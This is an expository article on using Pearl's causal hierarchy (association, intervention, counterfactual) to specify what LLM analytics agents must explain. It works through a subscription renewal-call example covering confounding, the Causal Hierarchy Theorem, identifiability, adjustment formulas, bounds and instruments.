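# Pearl's causal hierarchy as a way to specify what an analytics agent must be able to explain

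## What analytics agents are asked, and the three kinds of question

An analytics agent is a language-model system that turns a plain-language question into database queries and code, runs them and reports an answer. Companies build or buy such agents so that staff who can't write queries can get figures without waiting for an analyst. OpenAI has one for internal use. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes the platform it works on, which has 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. Finding the right table can take up a good part of the time these users spend on an analysis.

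These systems are also loosely called "data agents." Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, object that people apply the term both to simple chatbots and to products that vendors market as autonomous data scientists. Their definition covers tuning and cleaning databases as well as analysis. They propose grading the systems by autonomy on six levels, from none to full, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. These levels describe how work is divided between the person and the agent, but not which questions the agent can answer soundly, and Luo and colleagues list causal reasoning among the open problems.

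### From a question to an answer

*Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) for business databases. Its example of the easiest class of question is a request for the total sales of Labubu, a collectible toy, on September 1, 2025. The agent first looks up which tables exist and what their columns hold. It then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to add up the sale amounts in every row with the right product and date. The database runs the query and returns a table containing one number. Finally, the agent's language model reads that table alongside the original question and writes a sentence or a short report.

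Li and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps: S = h(Q, D, K, P), then R = e(S), then A = f(Q, R, K). Q is the question, D the schema (the layout of the database's tables and columns), K background knowledge such as a description of the business or web search results, and P the prompts. The model writes the queries S, the database executes them to give the results R, and the model composes the answer A. Only the second step is a computation over the company's records. A sum or average doesn't include a reason for its value, so if the answer gives one, the model usually supplied it in the last step. That reason may be well supported by K, or it may come only from a general sense of how businesses work.

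Commercial agents add more steps around the same core. According to Microsoft's December 2025 documentation, the Fabric data agent checks the user's permissions, chooses among data sources, rewords the question and validates the query before running it. Some agents also work in a loop. When a faulty filter leaves a result with zero rows, OpenAI's agent looks for the mistake and tries again. Databricks' documentation page *Genie Agents concepts* describes one mode for questions that a single query can answer and another that plans, runs several queries and writes a report. Databricks recommends the second, slower mode for complex questions, such as investigating why a metric changed.

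### Reporting a metric and explaining it

That example moves from reporting a metric to explaining it. A metric is any figure a company tracks, such as revenue or weekly users, and reporting one means stating what the records contain. In the "reasoning track" of *RDL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for questions over databases, the observable state of the database determines every answer, so a correct query is enough. Explaining a metric means stating what caused the figure, and a correct query may reveal very little about that. Microsoft said in December 2025 that its agent could handle facts, totals, rankings and filters, but could not give explanations or analyse underlying causes.

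Xu and colleagues give an example of each task. One user asked OpenAI's agent to compare ChatGPT's weekly active users on October 6, 2025, with the number at the time of the company's 2023 developer conference. The answer was about 800 million, up from about 100 million. Another user asked why the use of connectors had dipped in December, and the agent answered that a logging fault that began on November 13 had caused an undercount. The usage table would contain the same dip whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues present this answer as a benefit of letting the agent search the company's messages and documents, which record launches and incidents. They test the agent, however, by comparing its results with those of a hand-written "golden" query for each question. This is a fair test of the user count, but for the dip, a golden query could confirm the size of the fall and would leave the reason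 unchecked.

It is hard to determine how often staff ask for explanations. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) studied six companies that were building agents and lists open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" among the common types. Its benchmark leaves these questions out because they have no single stable answer to score against. *UniDataAgent* (2026) reports a test on 40 real questions from an enterprise, of which 22 depended on finding the right metric and scope, 11 required a full comparison across provinces, and 7 required a "business diagnosis" that combines several indicators. Forty questions can't establish what staff ask in general, and such a diagnosis may only involve reading several figures together.

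Li and colleagues include a class of explanatory questions. One example is why the revenue of a toy seller's New York shops fell over the last 90 days. They suggest that the answer could be a competitor's new shop or trouble with supply and stock. Both explanations are plausible, but they would call for quite different responses from the manager, and the revenue table alone gives no reason to prefer either.

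A partial remedy is metric decomposition, which splits the change in a metric arithmetically into the contributions of segments or components. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, required it of an internal agent at a large online marketplace. When comparing first-quarter revenue with the year before, the agent had to split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project. In one representative run, its headline figures came within about 0.3% of the expert's, but it skipped the split. The stronger of the two model configurations skipped the decomposition in 27 of 30 runs on finance questions. The split matters because a fall in projects calls for different inquiries than a fall in revenue per project. However, it shows only which component fell, not why customers started fewer projects.

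Kolli and colleagues could catch the omission because experts had already written down what a good answer must contain. Their entry for a question may list required and prohibited sources, date windows, filters, the steps of the decomposition, acceptable ranges for the numbers and claims the answer must not make. Writing and reviewing an entry took a data scientist a few hours. Each entry is a specification, a written statement of what a system must do, with tests that show whether it does it. Kolli and colleagues also treat unsupported causal claims as a separate type of failure. To specify this failure, a designer must decide what counts as support, which requires some theory of causal questions.

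### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, set out such a theory in *Causality* (2000), whose first chapter contains his causal hierarchy. *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie for general readers, presents the hierarchy as a ladder, hence the word "rung". It sorts questions by the kind of information an answer needs. Pearl gives the same table of typical questions in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, and in an article, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018). In shortened form it runs:

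| Rung | Activity | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | How would seeing X change my belief in Y? | What does a survey tell us about the election results? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | What if I do X? | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining, looking back | Why? Was it X that caused Y? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

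An association question, on rung 1, is about which things occur together in observed data. For example, a shop can see from its receipts that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. In Pearl's terms, a forecast from past patterns is also association, as long as nobody intends to change anything. *RDL-Bench* puts forecasts on a separate track because no query can return an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

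An intervention question, on rung 2, is about what would happen if someone deliberately set something, such as a price. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records may include weeks when the price was high, but there was some reason for that, perhaps a shortage that raised prices in every other shop too. Customers who had nowhere cheaper to go then may leave if only this shop raises its price. Pearl argues that the shop can't answer the question from sales data alone unless it can reproduce the old market conditions exactly.

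A counterfactual question, on rung 3, asks what would have happened to the same cases if something had been different, given what did happen. Someone with a headache who wonders whether to take an aspirin is asking a rung 2 question, about an action still to come. If she takes it and the headache is gone an hour later, she may wonder whether the pill cured it or it would have passed anyway, which is a rung 3 question. Even a large trial of aspirin wouldn't settle her own case, because nobody can observe the same headache without the pill.

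On Pearl's account, information from one rung can also answer questions on the rungs below it, but generally not questions on the rungs above. He puts "Why?" on the top rung. If he is right, the everyday request to explain a fall in renewals is among the most demanding an analytics agent receives. An agent that answers it from a table of who renewed commits a rung collapse, which means answering a higher-rung question with lower-rung evidence.

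### The renewal calls

Suppose a company sells a yearly subscription, and its staff phone some customers a few weeks before their renewal date. Staff don't have time to phone everyone, so they mostly choose customers who have used the product a lot recently. The database records usage, calls and renewals. A manager asks the company's analytics agent whether the calls work.

That short question has at least three readings, one for each rung:

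- **Association:** do customers who got a call renew more often than customers who didn't?
- **Intervention:** what share of customers would renew if the company phoned all of them, and what share if it phoned none?
- **Counterfactual:** among the customers who got a call and renewed, how many would have renewed without it?

One query answers the association question, and its result can help predict renewals from this month's call list. A manager deciding whether to hire more callers needs an answer to the intervention question. The counterfactual question comes up if the call team wants a bonus for the renewals it saved. The figure from the first query doesn't answer these other two questions, though it looks as if it does. Heavy users tend to renew anyway, so the customers on the call list would renew at a high rate even if every call went to voicemail.

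Recent usage is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes them correlated even if the action doesn't affect the outcome. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In this case, arrows run from usage to both calls and renewals, and a third arrow, from calls to renewals, represents the effect the manager wants to know about. Pearl draws the same triangle for a drug, recovery and the patient's gender.

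In his notation, the association question concerns P(renewal | call), the probability that a customer renews given that a call took place. The intervention question concerns P(renewal | do(call)). The do-operator, written do(X = x), means that someone sets X to the value x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Here, do(call) removes the influence of usage on who gets a call. In practice, the company can achieve this with a randomised experiment, tossing a coin for each customer to decide whether to phone. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of heavy and light users, and a difference in renewals too large to be chance is due to the calls.

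Without an experiment, the company has its records and whatever it can safely assume about how they were produced. For this case, Pearl describes an "inference engine" that takes the query, the data and the causal assumptions as inputs. The engine produces a recipe for computing the answer, or exits with failure because the query is not identifiable, which means roughly that the assumptions and the data are consistent with more than one answer. The three-line agent procedure of Li and colleagues also takes in a question and data, along with background knowledge, K, which may or may not include a causal graph. Unlike Pearl's engine, it has no step at which the agent declines to answer because the evidence would not support an answer.

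### Explaining the business and explaining the answer

In this field, "explanation" can mean an account of the business or an account of the agent's own work. The manager can ask why renewals fell, or how the agent arrived at its figure. Vendors currently put a good deal of effort into the second kind. Databricks can show the source tables, a summary and the SQL query with a response, and OpenAI's agent summarises its assumptions and steps and links to the underlying results. A colleague can use these to catch a wrong table or date range, but they don't protect her from a bad causal inference. An agent could show its full comparison of customers with and without a call, make no mistake in the query or the arithmetic, and still wrongly conclude that the calls work. Most of what follows concerns explanations of the business.

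Pearl's hierarchy appeals to designers because it might turn a list of expected questions into a list of requirements. Association questions would require correct queries, intervention questions would require an experiment or a defensible causal graph, and counterfactual questions would require still more. But knowing a question's rung may not be enough to tell a designer what the agent must be able to do. A company's records can be sufficient for one question but not for another on the same rung, and managers seldom word a question so that its rung is clear.

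## How the rungs are defined, and why a lower one cannot answer a higher one

Pearl's definition of the rungs starts from the process that produces the data. He describes that process with a structural causal model, which consists of equations that determine each variable's value and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. Anyone who knew the complete model of a business could compute the answer to any question about it on any rung. Companies almost never have such a model, but an invented one is still useful because readers can see all its equations and easily check which answers the records alone would have given.

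Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write such a model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is the set of background factors, which the model does not explain.
- V is the set of observed variables, such as the columns of a table.
- F contains one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value from some of the other observed variables and some of the background factors.
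- P(U) is the probability of each combination of background factors.

Each combination of unrecorded values, written u, represents one unit, such as a customer in her particular circumstances. Given u, the equations determine the value of every other variable. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the equations can be solved in order.

### A model of the renewal calls

Bareinboim and colleagues work through a drug example that also fits the renewal calls. A patient with natural resistance to the disease corresponds to a customer committed to the product, the symptom to high usage, the drug to the call, and survival to renewal. The probabilities below are theirs or follow from their equations, and no company measured them.

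A quarter of the customers are committed, which the database does not record. Three more background factors, independent of commitment and of each other, supply the element of chance in the three equations:

- Usage is high for 95% of committed customers and low for everyone else.
- Staff phone customers with high usage and skip those with low usage 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time they do the reverse.
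- A customer who gets a call renews if she is committed and leaves if she isn't. Without a call, 70% of customers behave in the same way and 30% do the opposite.

A plausible reading of the last equation is that a call makes customers decide whether to renew. Without a call, some committed customers forget to renew, and some uncommitted ones never get round to cancelling. Commitment is the confounder, and usage matters only because staff use it to decide whom to call.

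For 10,000 customers, the equations give these numbers:

| | Committed | Not committed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a call | 2,150, all renew | 750, none renew | 2,900, of whom 2,150 renew |
| No call | 350, of whom 245 renew | 6,750, of whom 2,025 renew | 7,100, of whom 2,270 renew |

An analytics agent that queries calls and renewals sees only the right-hand column.

### Three calculations with the same equations

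On every rung, the calculation adds up the probabilities P(u) of the possible units u that meet some condition. The rungs differ in what changes, if any, are made to the equations first. Below, Y(u) is the value of Y for unit u, and Yₓ(u) is the value Y would take for that unit if X were set to x.

| Rung | Treatment of the equations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Solve them as they stand | P(y): add up P(u) wherever Y(u) = y |
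| 2. Intervention | Replace the equation for X with the constant x, then solve | P(y \| do(x)): add up P(u) wherever Yₓ(u) = y |
| 3. Counterfactual | Solve two or more versions for the same u | P(yₓ, y′ₓ′): add up P(u) wherever Yₓ(u) = y and Yₓ′(u) = y′ |

**Association.** The four background factors have two values each, which gives 16 combinations. Of the 2,900 customers who got a call, 2,150 renewed (0.741). Of the 7,100 who did not get a call, 2,270 renewed (0.320). The calls seem to raise the renewal rate by 42 percentage points.

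**Intervention.** To find out what would happen if the company phoned everyone, we replace the equation for calls with "call = 1" and leave the others alone. The 2,500 committed customers now renew and nobody else does, so the renewal rate is 0.25. With "call = 0", 70% of the committed customers and 30% of the rest renew, for a total of 4,000 people and a rate of 0.40. The renewal rate would therefore be 15 points lower if the company phoned everyone than if it phoned no one, although calls seemed to help in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues trace this way of representing an action, by changing an equation, to econometrics and to work by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

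Cancelling the calls because of these two figures would be a mistake. Now, 4,420 of the 10,000 customers renew, more than would renew if staff called everyone or no one, because staff mostly call the customers whom a call helps. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about the physicians in their version of the example, who were good at choosing whom to treat.

**Counterfactual.** Of the 4,830 customers who got no call and left, how many would have renewed if someone had phoned? To find out, we solve the equations twice for each combination of background factors, once as they stand and once with "call = 1". We keep the combinations in which the unaltered equations give what happened, no call and no renewal. Their total probability is 0.483. The combinations that also give renewal under the altered equations have a total probability of 0.0105. Dividing 0.0105 by 0.483 gives about 0.022,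 so a call would have kept 105 of these customers, or 2.2%.

This is far below the 25% for customers in general because it takes the customer's outcome into account. Someone who left without a call was probably not committed, and a call doesn't help keep such customers. We can use the same method to answer the call team's question about its bonus. Of the 2,150 customers who got a call and renewed, 70% would have renewed anyway, so the team saved 645 renewals. It also lost 225 uncommitted customers who would have renewed without a call.

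### Same records, different effects

All of these answers depended on knowing the equations. Two pairs of toy models show what goes missing without them.

Suppose a table has two columns, X and Y, which contain only 0s and 1s. The columns agree in every row, and half the rows contain 1s. One explanation is that a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. Another is that the coin sets both columns, and neither affects the other.

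| | Y copies X | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | X = U, Y = X | X = U, Y = U |
| Records | Half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | Half (0, 0), half (1, 1) |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 1 | 1/2 |

Setting X to 1 replaces the equation for X. In the model where Y copies X, Y also becomes 1. In the model where both follow the coin, Y still follows it and is 1 half the time. The two models give every possible table of records the same probability, so a method that takes only the table as input cannot distinguish them, and any figure it produces for the effect of X is wrong for at least one of them.

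The number of causal models that fit the same records grows quickly with the number of columns. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers n variables arranged in a tree, where a coin flip sets the root variable and every other variable copies its parent. There are nⁿ⁻¹ such trees, or a billion for ten variables. They all generate the same records, but any two differ on the effect of at least one intervention.

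Setting X to 1 a few dozen times and observing Y would answer the question for the two-column table, but no experiment can answer it for the second pair of models.

This time the company tosses a coin for each customer to decide whether to phone her. A second fair coin represents everything else about the customer. In the "no effect" model, the second coin alone decides whether she renews. In the "reversal" model, a call reverses the second coin's result.

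| Second coin | No effect: without a call | No effect: with a call | Reversal: without a call | Reversal: with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Renews |
| 1 | Renews | Renews | Renews | Leaves |

In both models, half of the customers renew with a call and half renew without one. The company's experiment finds no difference between the two groups, and repeating it on more customers would only confirm the result. The models differ about a customer who got a call and left. Under "no effect", her coin showed 0, and she would have left without the call too. Under "reversal", it showed 1, and she would have renewed without the call. The experiment observes each customer either with a call or without one, so it shows the proportions in each column of the table but not how the entries pair up along a row. Bareinboim et al. and Emadi both use versions of this construction.

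Some critics doubt that the counterfactual question has an answer if no experiment can separate the two models. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge this kind of scepticism, citing the statistician Philip Dawid on rung 3. They hold that anyone who accepts that some structural causal model describes a domain has also accepted all three rungs, whether or not anyone can find out what the model is. The toy example gives a practical reason to agree with them. If a company discovered some sign of how the second coin had landed, it could keep every customer under "reversal" by phoning exactly the right people, but under "no effect" it would lose half of them whatever it did.

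Experiments can measure some rung 3 quantities. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, which can measure how people who would naturally have received one treatment fare under another. For the renewal calls, staff could write down whom they would phone, and a coin toss could then determine who actually gets a call. In the model with committed customers, this experiment would find that calls raise renewals from 59.7% to 74.1% among the people staff pick and cut them from 32.0% to 4.9% among the rest. It still could not measure the probability that a given customer would renew with a call and leave without one.

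### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Toy models prove that information from a lower rung can fail to answer a question on a higher one, but not how often this happens. If such failures were rare, a designer might reasonably ignore them. Pearl stated the rule that questions on a higher rung cannot be answered from a lower one in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), and Bareinboim and colleagues later formalized it as a theorem and proved it.

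The theorem relies on a definition of collapse that compares the true model of a system with every other structural causal model that has the same observed variables. A higher rung collapses to a lower one if every such model that agrees with the true one on all lower-rung facts also agrees with it on all higher-rung facts. Collapse in this sense is a property of the system. It would make the mistake called rung collapse harmless, because lower-rung evidence would determine the higher-rung answers.

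By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the structural causal models in which any rung collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero among all such models over a given finite set of observed variables. The theorem treats models as identical if they agree on every counterfactual.

Lebesgue measure extends the ordinary notion of length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A finite list of probabilities determines everything a model implies on rung 3, so each model can be treated as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The points where a collapse occurs take up no volume in this space, just as a line across a page takes up no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has probability 0 of having a collapse. The usual summary, that the rungs almost always remain distinct, uses "almost always" in this sense.

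The assumptions are weak. There must be finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. The equations must not be circular but can otherwise take any form, and hidden common causes are allowed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the principle to models whose variables summarise finer ones, as most business metrics do.

Models in which a lower rung can answer a higher one form a set of measure zero, but some do exist. In the model where Y copies X, for example, rung 2 answers rung 3. Setting X to 1 always makes Y equal to 1, and setting X to 0 always makes it 0, so the two experiments together also show what would have happened in every past case. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that the same holds for any fully deterministic model over finitely many variables.

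Rung 1 data never fully determine the answers at rung 2. If the records show any dependence between variables, there is always a model that fits them in which one hidden factor sets every value in a row and no variable affects another. If they show no dependence, a model that fits them can still include an effect that doesn't show up in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a treatment that is uncorrelated with recovery in the data, yet would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4 if everybody received it.

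A collapse would require the lower rung to settle every question on the higher one. Without a collapse, the theorem therefore guarantees only that at least one higher-rung question stays open, and it might not be the one a manager asked. Ibeling and Icard examine six standard "probabilities of causation", which are closer to real requests. One is the chance that a customer who got a call and renewed would have left without it. They prove that experimental data fail to determine any of the six except in a "meager" set of cases, meaning a set that is negligible in the topological sense.

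Their result also covers systems with infinitely many variables. It implies that no statistical test can verify an assumption that would justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions, even with data from every conceivable experiment, so a company cannot use such a test to show that its own system is an exception. If a thousand calls all ended in renewal, the rule behind them might always hold, or it might fail once in a million calls. Confidence that it always holds has to come from knowing the mechanism. For example, a company can be sure that an expired card suspends an account if its own engineers wrote the code that does it.

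### Why more data does not help

More data would only reduce sampling error. With a million more customers, the company could estimate the 0.741 and the 0.320 very precisely, but it still could not learn from the records that phoning everyone would give 0.25. More computing power would not help either, because the same models would still fit the records equally well.

Emadi gives an extreme case in which ten switches and ten lamps all follow one master coin, so the records show either everything on or everything off. Each switch may or may not be wired to each lamp, and a lamp goes off if any switch wired to it is turned off. The 100 possible wires allow 2¹⁰⁰ wirings, all of which produce the same records. If every wiring is equally likely, a learner with unlimited records has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting all the effects right. Ten experiments, each turning off one switch, would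 be enough, provided that each ran long enough to measure its result exactly. Emadi designed this family of models to be hard, and real records usually contain more clues. The case is still a fair warning that even a very large data warehouse may not reveal the effects of a company's actions if the company has never run an experiment.

### What assumptions add

The theorem compares the true model with every other model over the same variables, however implausible. Causal assumptions rule out some of these. The answer to a question becomes identifiable once all the remaining models that fit the data agree on it. In the two-column table, for instance, it would be enough to know that X comes before Y and that they have no common cause, which rules out the shared coin.

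The renewal calls work in the same way. Suppose the company can defend a causal graph in which the decision to phone depends on usage, chance and nothing else that affects renewal. Comparing customers with the same usage then yields exactly 0.25 and 0.40 from the records of usage, calls and renewals, even though the database does not record commitment. This is why Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. They connect it to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". Under the theorem, an agent's assumptions can come from a colleague or from the text on which its language model was trained, but wrong assumptions will produce a wrong answer.

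What can be inferred from a causal graph depends on which variables are unrecorded. Emadi shows that a known graph is enough to recover the effects of all interventions from the records, provided that every combination of values sometimes occurs and that the variables have independent background factors. If there is a hidden common cause, the graph and records may not be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and an unrecorded factor affects both. The models also produce identical records, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other. An agent with this graph and perfect records could not justify reporting a single figure for the effect, but it could report bounds, ask for an experiment, or abstain.

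## When recorded data can answer a question about an action

A company that has never experimented with its renewal calls may still be able to work out their effect from its records. This depends on the causal graph and which variables the database holds.

### What identifiability means

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) defines a quantity φ as identifiable from information θ if any two structural causal models that fit a description T and agree on θ also agree on φ. For an intervention question, T is the causal graph, θ is the joint distribution of the recorded variables (leaving sampling error aside), and φ is P(y | do(x)). If every model that fits the graph and the data gives the same answer, that answer is correct whichever model is true, as long as the graph is correct.

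Two models that fit the recorded data but give different answers are enough to prove that a quantity is not identifiable. The earlier pair of models, with the answers 5/8 and 1/4, proves this for a graph in which X affects Y and an unrecorded factor affects both. Shpitser and Pearl call this the "bow arc" graph and describe it as the simplest one in which the usual methods fail. The renewal calls have the same graph if the database holds no usage figures.

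### Back-door adjustment

A path in a causal graph is a chain of arrows that can point in either direction. A back-door path from the action to the outcome starts with an arrow that points into the action. The renewal calls have one such path: call ← usage ← commitment → renewal. It makes calls and renewals correlated even if calls have no effect on renewal.

Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases where that variable has the same value. This usually blocks the paths that run through the variable. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrowheads on the path meet. A path through a collider is already blocked, and conditioning on the collider, or on anything it affects, opens the path.

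A set of recorded variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the action affects. The effect is then identifiable by this formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In words, find the outcome rate for the action within each group z, then average these rates using each group's share of the whole population. Usage satisfies the criterion for the renewal calls, and the model from the previous section gives these figures:

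| Usage | Share of customers | Renewal rate with a call | Renewal rate without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2375 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| Low | 0.7625 | 0.0164 | 0.3066 |

- **Phoning everyone:** 0.2375 × 1.000 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.2375 + 0.0125 = 0.25
- **Phoning no one:** 0.2375 × 0.700 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.166 + 0.234 = 0.40

Calculating these rates earlier required the full equations. Simply comparing 0.741 with 0.320 gave the wrong answer because 74% of the customers who got a call were heavy users, but only 3% of those who did not. The formula weights both groups as if 24% of each were heavy users.

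The formula also needs overlap, meaning that each usage group must contain some customers who got a call and some who didn't. Here, overlap exists only because staff break their own rule 10% of the time. If they always phoned heavy users and never phoned light ones, two of the four renewal rates in the table couldn't be calculated. Even with the exceptions, the 0.0164 renewal rate is imprecise, because a dataset of 10,000 customers would include only about 760 light users who got a call, of whom 12 or 13 renewed. An agent can find empty or small cells with one query that counts the customers in each.

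Bareinboim and colleagues show that adjusting for every column the action does not affect works if no hidden factor influences two or more of the recorded variables. Adjusting for columns that the action does affect can bias the estimate. Suppose a manager reviews an account whenever staff have phoned the customer or the customer has complained. Among the reviewed accounts, every customer who got no call has complained. Complainers tend to leave, so within this group calls would look helpful even if they had no effect.

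### Front-door adjustment

Sometimes the effect is identifiable although nobody recorded the confounder. The front-door criterion uses a variable M that lies between the action and the outcome. It has three conditions:

- The action affects the outcome only through M.
- No open back-door path leads from the action to M.
- The action blocks every back-door path from M to the outcome.

The formula is then:

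P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Suppose a second company has no usage data, and its calls work only through a discount code that the phone system sends afterwards. The system is faulty. It sends the code to 90% of customers who got a call and to 10% of those who didn't, at random. Staff phone 30% of customers, and the renewal rates are as follows:

| | Got the code | No code |
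|---|---|---|
| Got a call | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| No call | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Of the customers who got a call, 78% renew, against 32% of the others, a gap of 46 points. To find the effect of the code, we compare customers with the same call status, then average the results, weighting them by the 30% who got a call and the 70% who didn't. If everyone had the code, 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59 would renew, and if no one had it, 0.39 would. A call raises the chance of getting the code from 0.1 to 0.9. If staff phoned everyone, 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.39 = 0.57 would therefore renew, and if they phoned no one, 0.41 would. The calls raise renewals by 16 points, and the other 30 points of the gap come from whom staff choose to phone.

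Few business processes are likely to meet these conditions. The formula gives a wrong answer if the conversation itself persuades some customers, or if keen customers are more likely to ask for a missing code.

### Do-calculus and the ID algorithm

Both formulas follow from Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Each rule applies when Y is independent of Z given X and W, which an analyst can check by looking for open paths between Y and Z in an altered copy of the graph.

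- **Rule 1, dropping an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y is independent of Z given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X.
- **Rule 2, replacing an action with an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if the same independence holds in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- **Rule 3, dropping an action:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the same independence holds in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into any member of Z that is not a cause, direct or indirect, of W once the arrows into X are gone.

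The back-door formula takes three lines. Here x is the call, y renewal and z usage:

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability.
2. = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x)), by rule 2. Without the arrow from call to renewal, only the back-door path connects them, and usage blocks it.
3. = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), by rule 3. Without the arrow from usage to call, those two variables are connected only through renewal, which is a collider.

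The last line contains no do-operator, so the company can compute it from its records.

Finding the right sequence of rules by hand can be hard. The ID algorithm, which Shpitser and Pearl describe as a simplified version of earlier work by Jin Tian, does it automatically. It discards the variables that have no influence on the outcome, sorts the rest into groups connected by hidden common causes, and tries to solve each group separately. If it solves them all, it combines the results into a formula. Otherwise it reports failure and returns a "hedge", the part of the graph that caused the failure.

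A hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes connect the members of each group, and both groups lead to the same end points, which influence the outcome. The action belongs only to the larger group. In the bow arc graph, the larger group contains the action and the outcome, and the smaller group contains only the outcome.

Shpitser and Pearl prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it fails, there are two models with the same graph and the same records but different values for the effect. Do-calculus is also complete, so if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the records, its formula can be derived with some sequence of the three rules. These results put no restrictions on the form of the equations, so after a failure, a further assumption, another column or an experiment might still settle the question.

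Completeness means that a designer doesn't have to rely on the agent's language model to judge identifiability. Later sections show how often agents misjudge it. The model can instead pass the graph and the question to a program and report the result. The designer can then test the requirement "abstain when the effect is not identifiable", but only relative to a graph that someone has to justify.

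### Bounds

When no single answer is identifiable, the records may still rule out some answers. Suppose the first company never recorded usage and knows only who got a call and who renewed. Among 10,000 customers, 2,150 got a call and renewed, and 750 got a call and left. Phoning everyone would change nothing for these 2,900 customers, so they would do the same again. The records don't show what the other 7,100 would do if called, so phoning everyone would produce between 2,150 and 9,250 renewals. Of those 7,100, 2,270 renewed without a call, so by the same reasoning, phoning no one would produce between 2,270 and 5,170 renewals.

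Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general form, where y′ means that the outcome does not occur:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′)

The effect of phoning everyone rather than no one therefore lies between 0.215 − 0.517 = −0.302 and 0.925 − 0.227 = 0.698. This range includes the true value, −0.15, but also a large benefit. Because one of the two outcomes is missing for each customer, the range is always exactly 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. Without further assumptions, records of an action and an outcome can never establish whether the action helps or harms on average.

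### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that shifts the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no causes with the outcome. Economists often use instruments when they cannot measure a confounder, but an instrument alone does not identify the average effect.

Suppose the company randomly puts half of its customers on a call list. Staff phone only people on the list, and they reach 60% of them. Of the customers on the list, 50% renew, against 44% of the others. The list is an instrument, and being on it raises the renewal rate by 6 percentage points. The whole increase comes from the 60% whom staff can reach, so within that group calls raise the rate by 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. This is the standard instrumental-variable estimate, the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the action.

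This is not enough for a manager who asks about all customers, because staff could not reach the remaining 40% and there is no evidence of how they respond to a call. If 30% of them renew without a call, a call could change their renewal rate by −30 to +70 points. The average effect over all customers is then between −6 and +34 points.

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, derive the tightest possible bounds for the general case, in which people may also do the opposite of what the instrument encourages. In their fictitious example, a marketer mails samples of an antacid called PeptAid to a random 10% of households. The people who take the drug turn out to have more ulcers than those who don't (50% against 26%), but the bounds show that it lowers the average risk by 15 to 23 percentage points, so here the instrument does settle the direction of the effect. Applying the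 standard formula to the same data gives 0.45 / −0.33, an impossible fall of 136 points. Balke and Pearl point out that the formula does not hold in general outside linear models. Under additional assumptions, it is correct for a subpopulation, but the data do not show who belongs to it.

### What an experiment adds and what it leaves open

If the company tosses a coin for each customer and staff always follow the result, the experiment gives 0.25 and 0.40 directly, without a graph or usage data. It still doesn't show how each customer would have fared under the alternative, as we saw with the "no effect" and "reversal" models. According to *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), no experiment can settle that without further assumptions.

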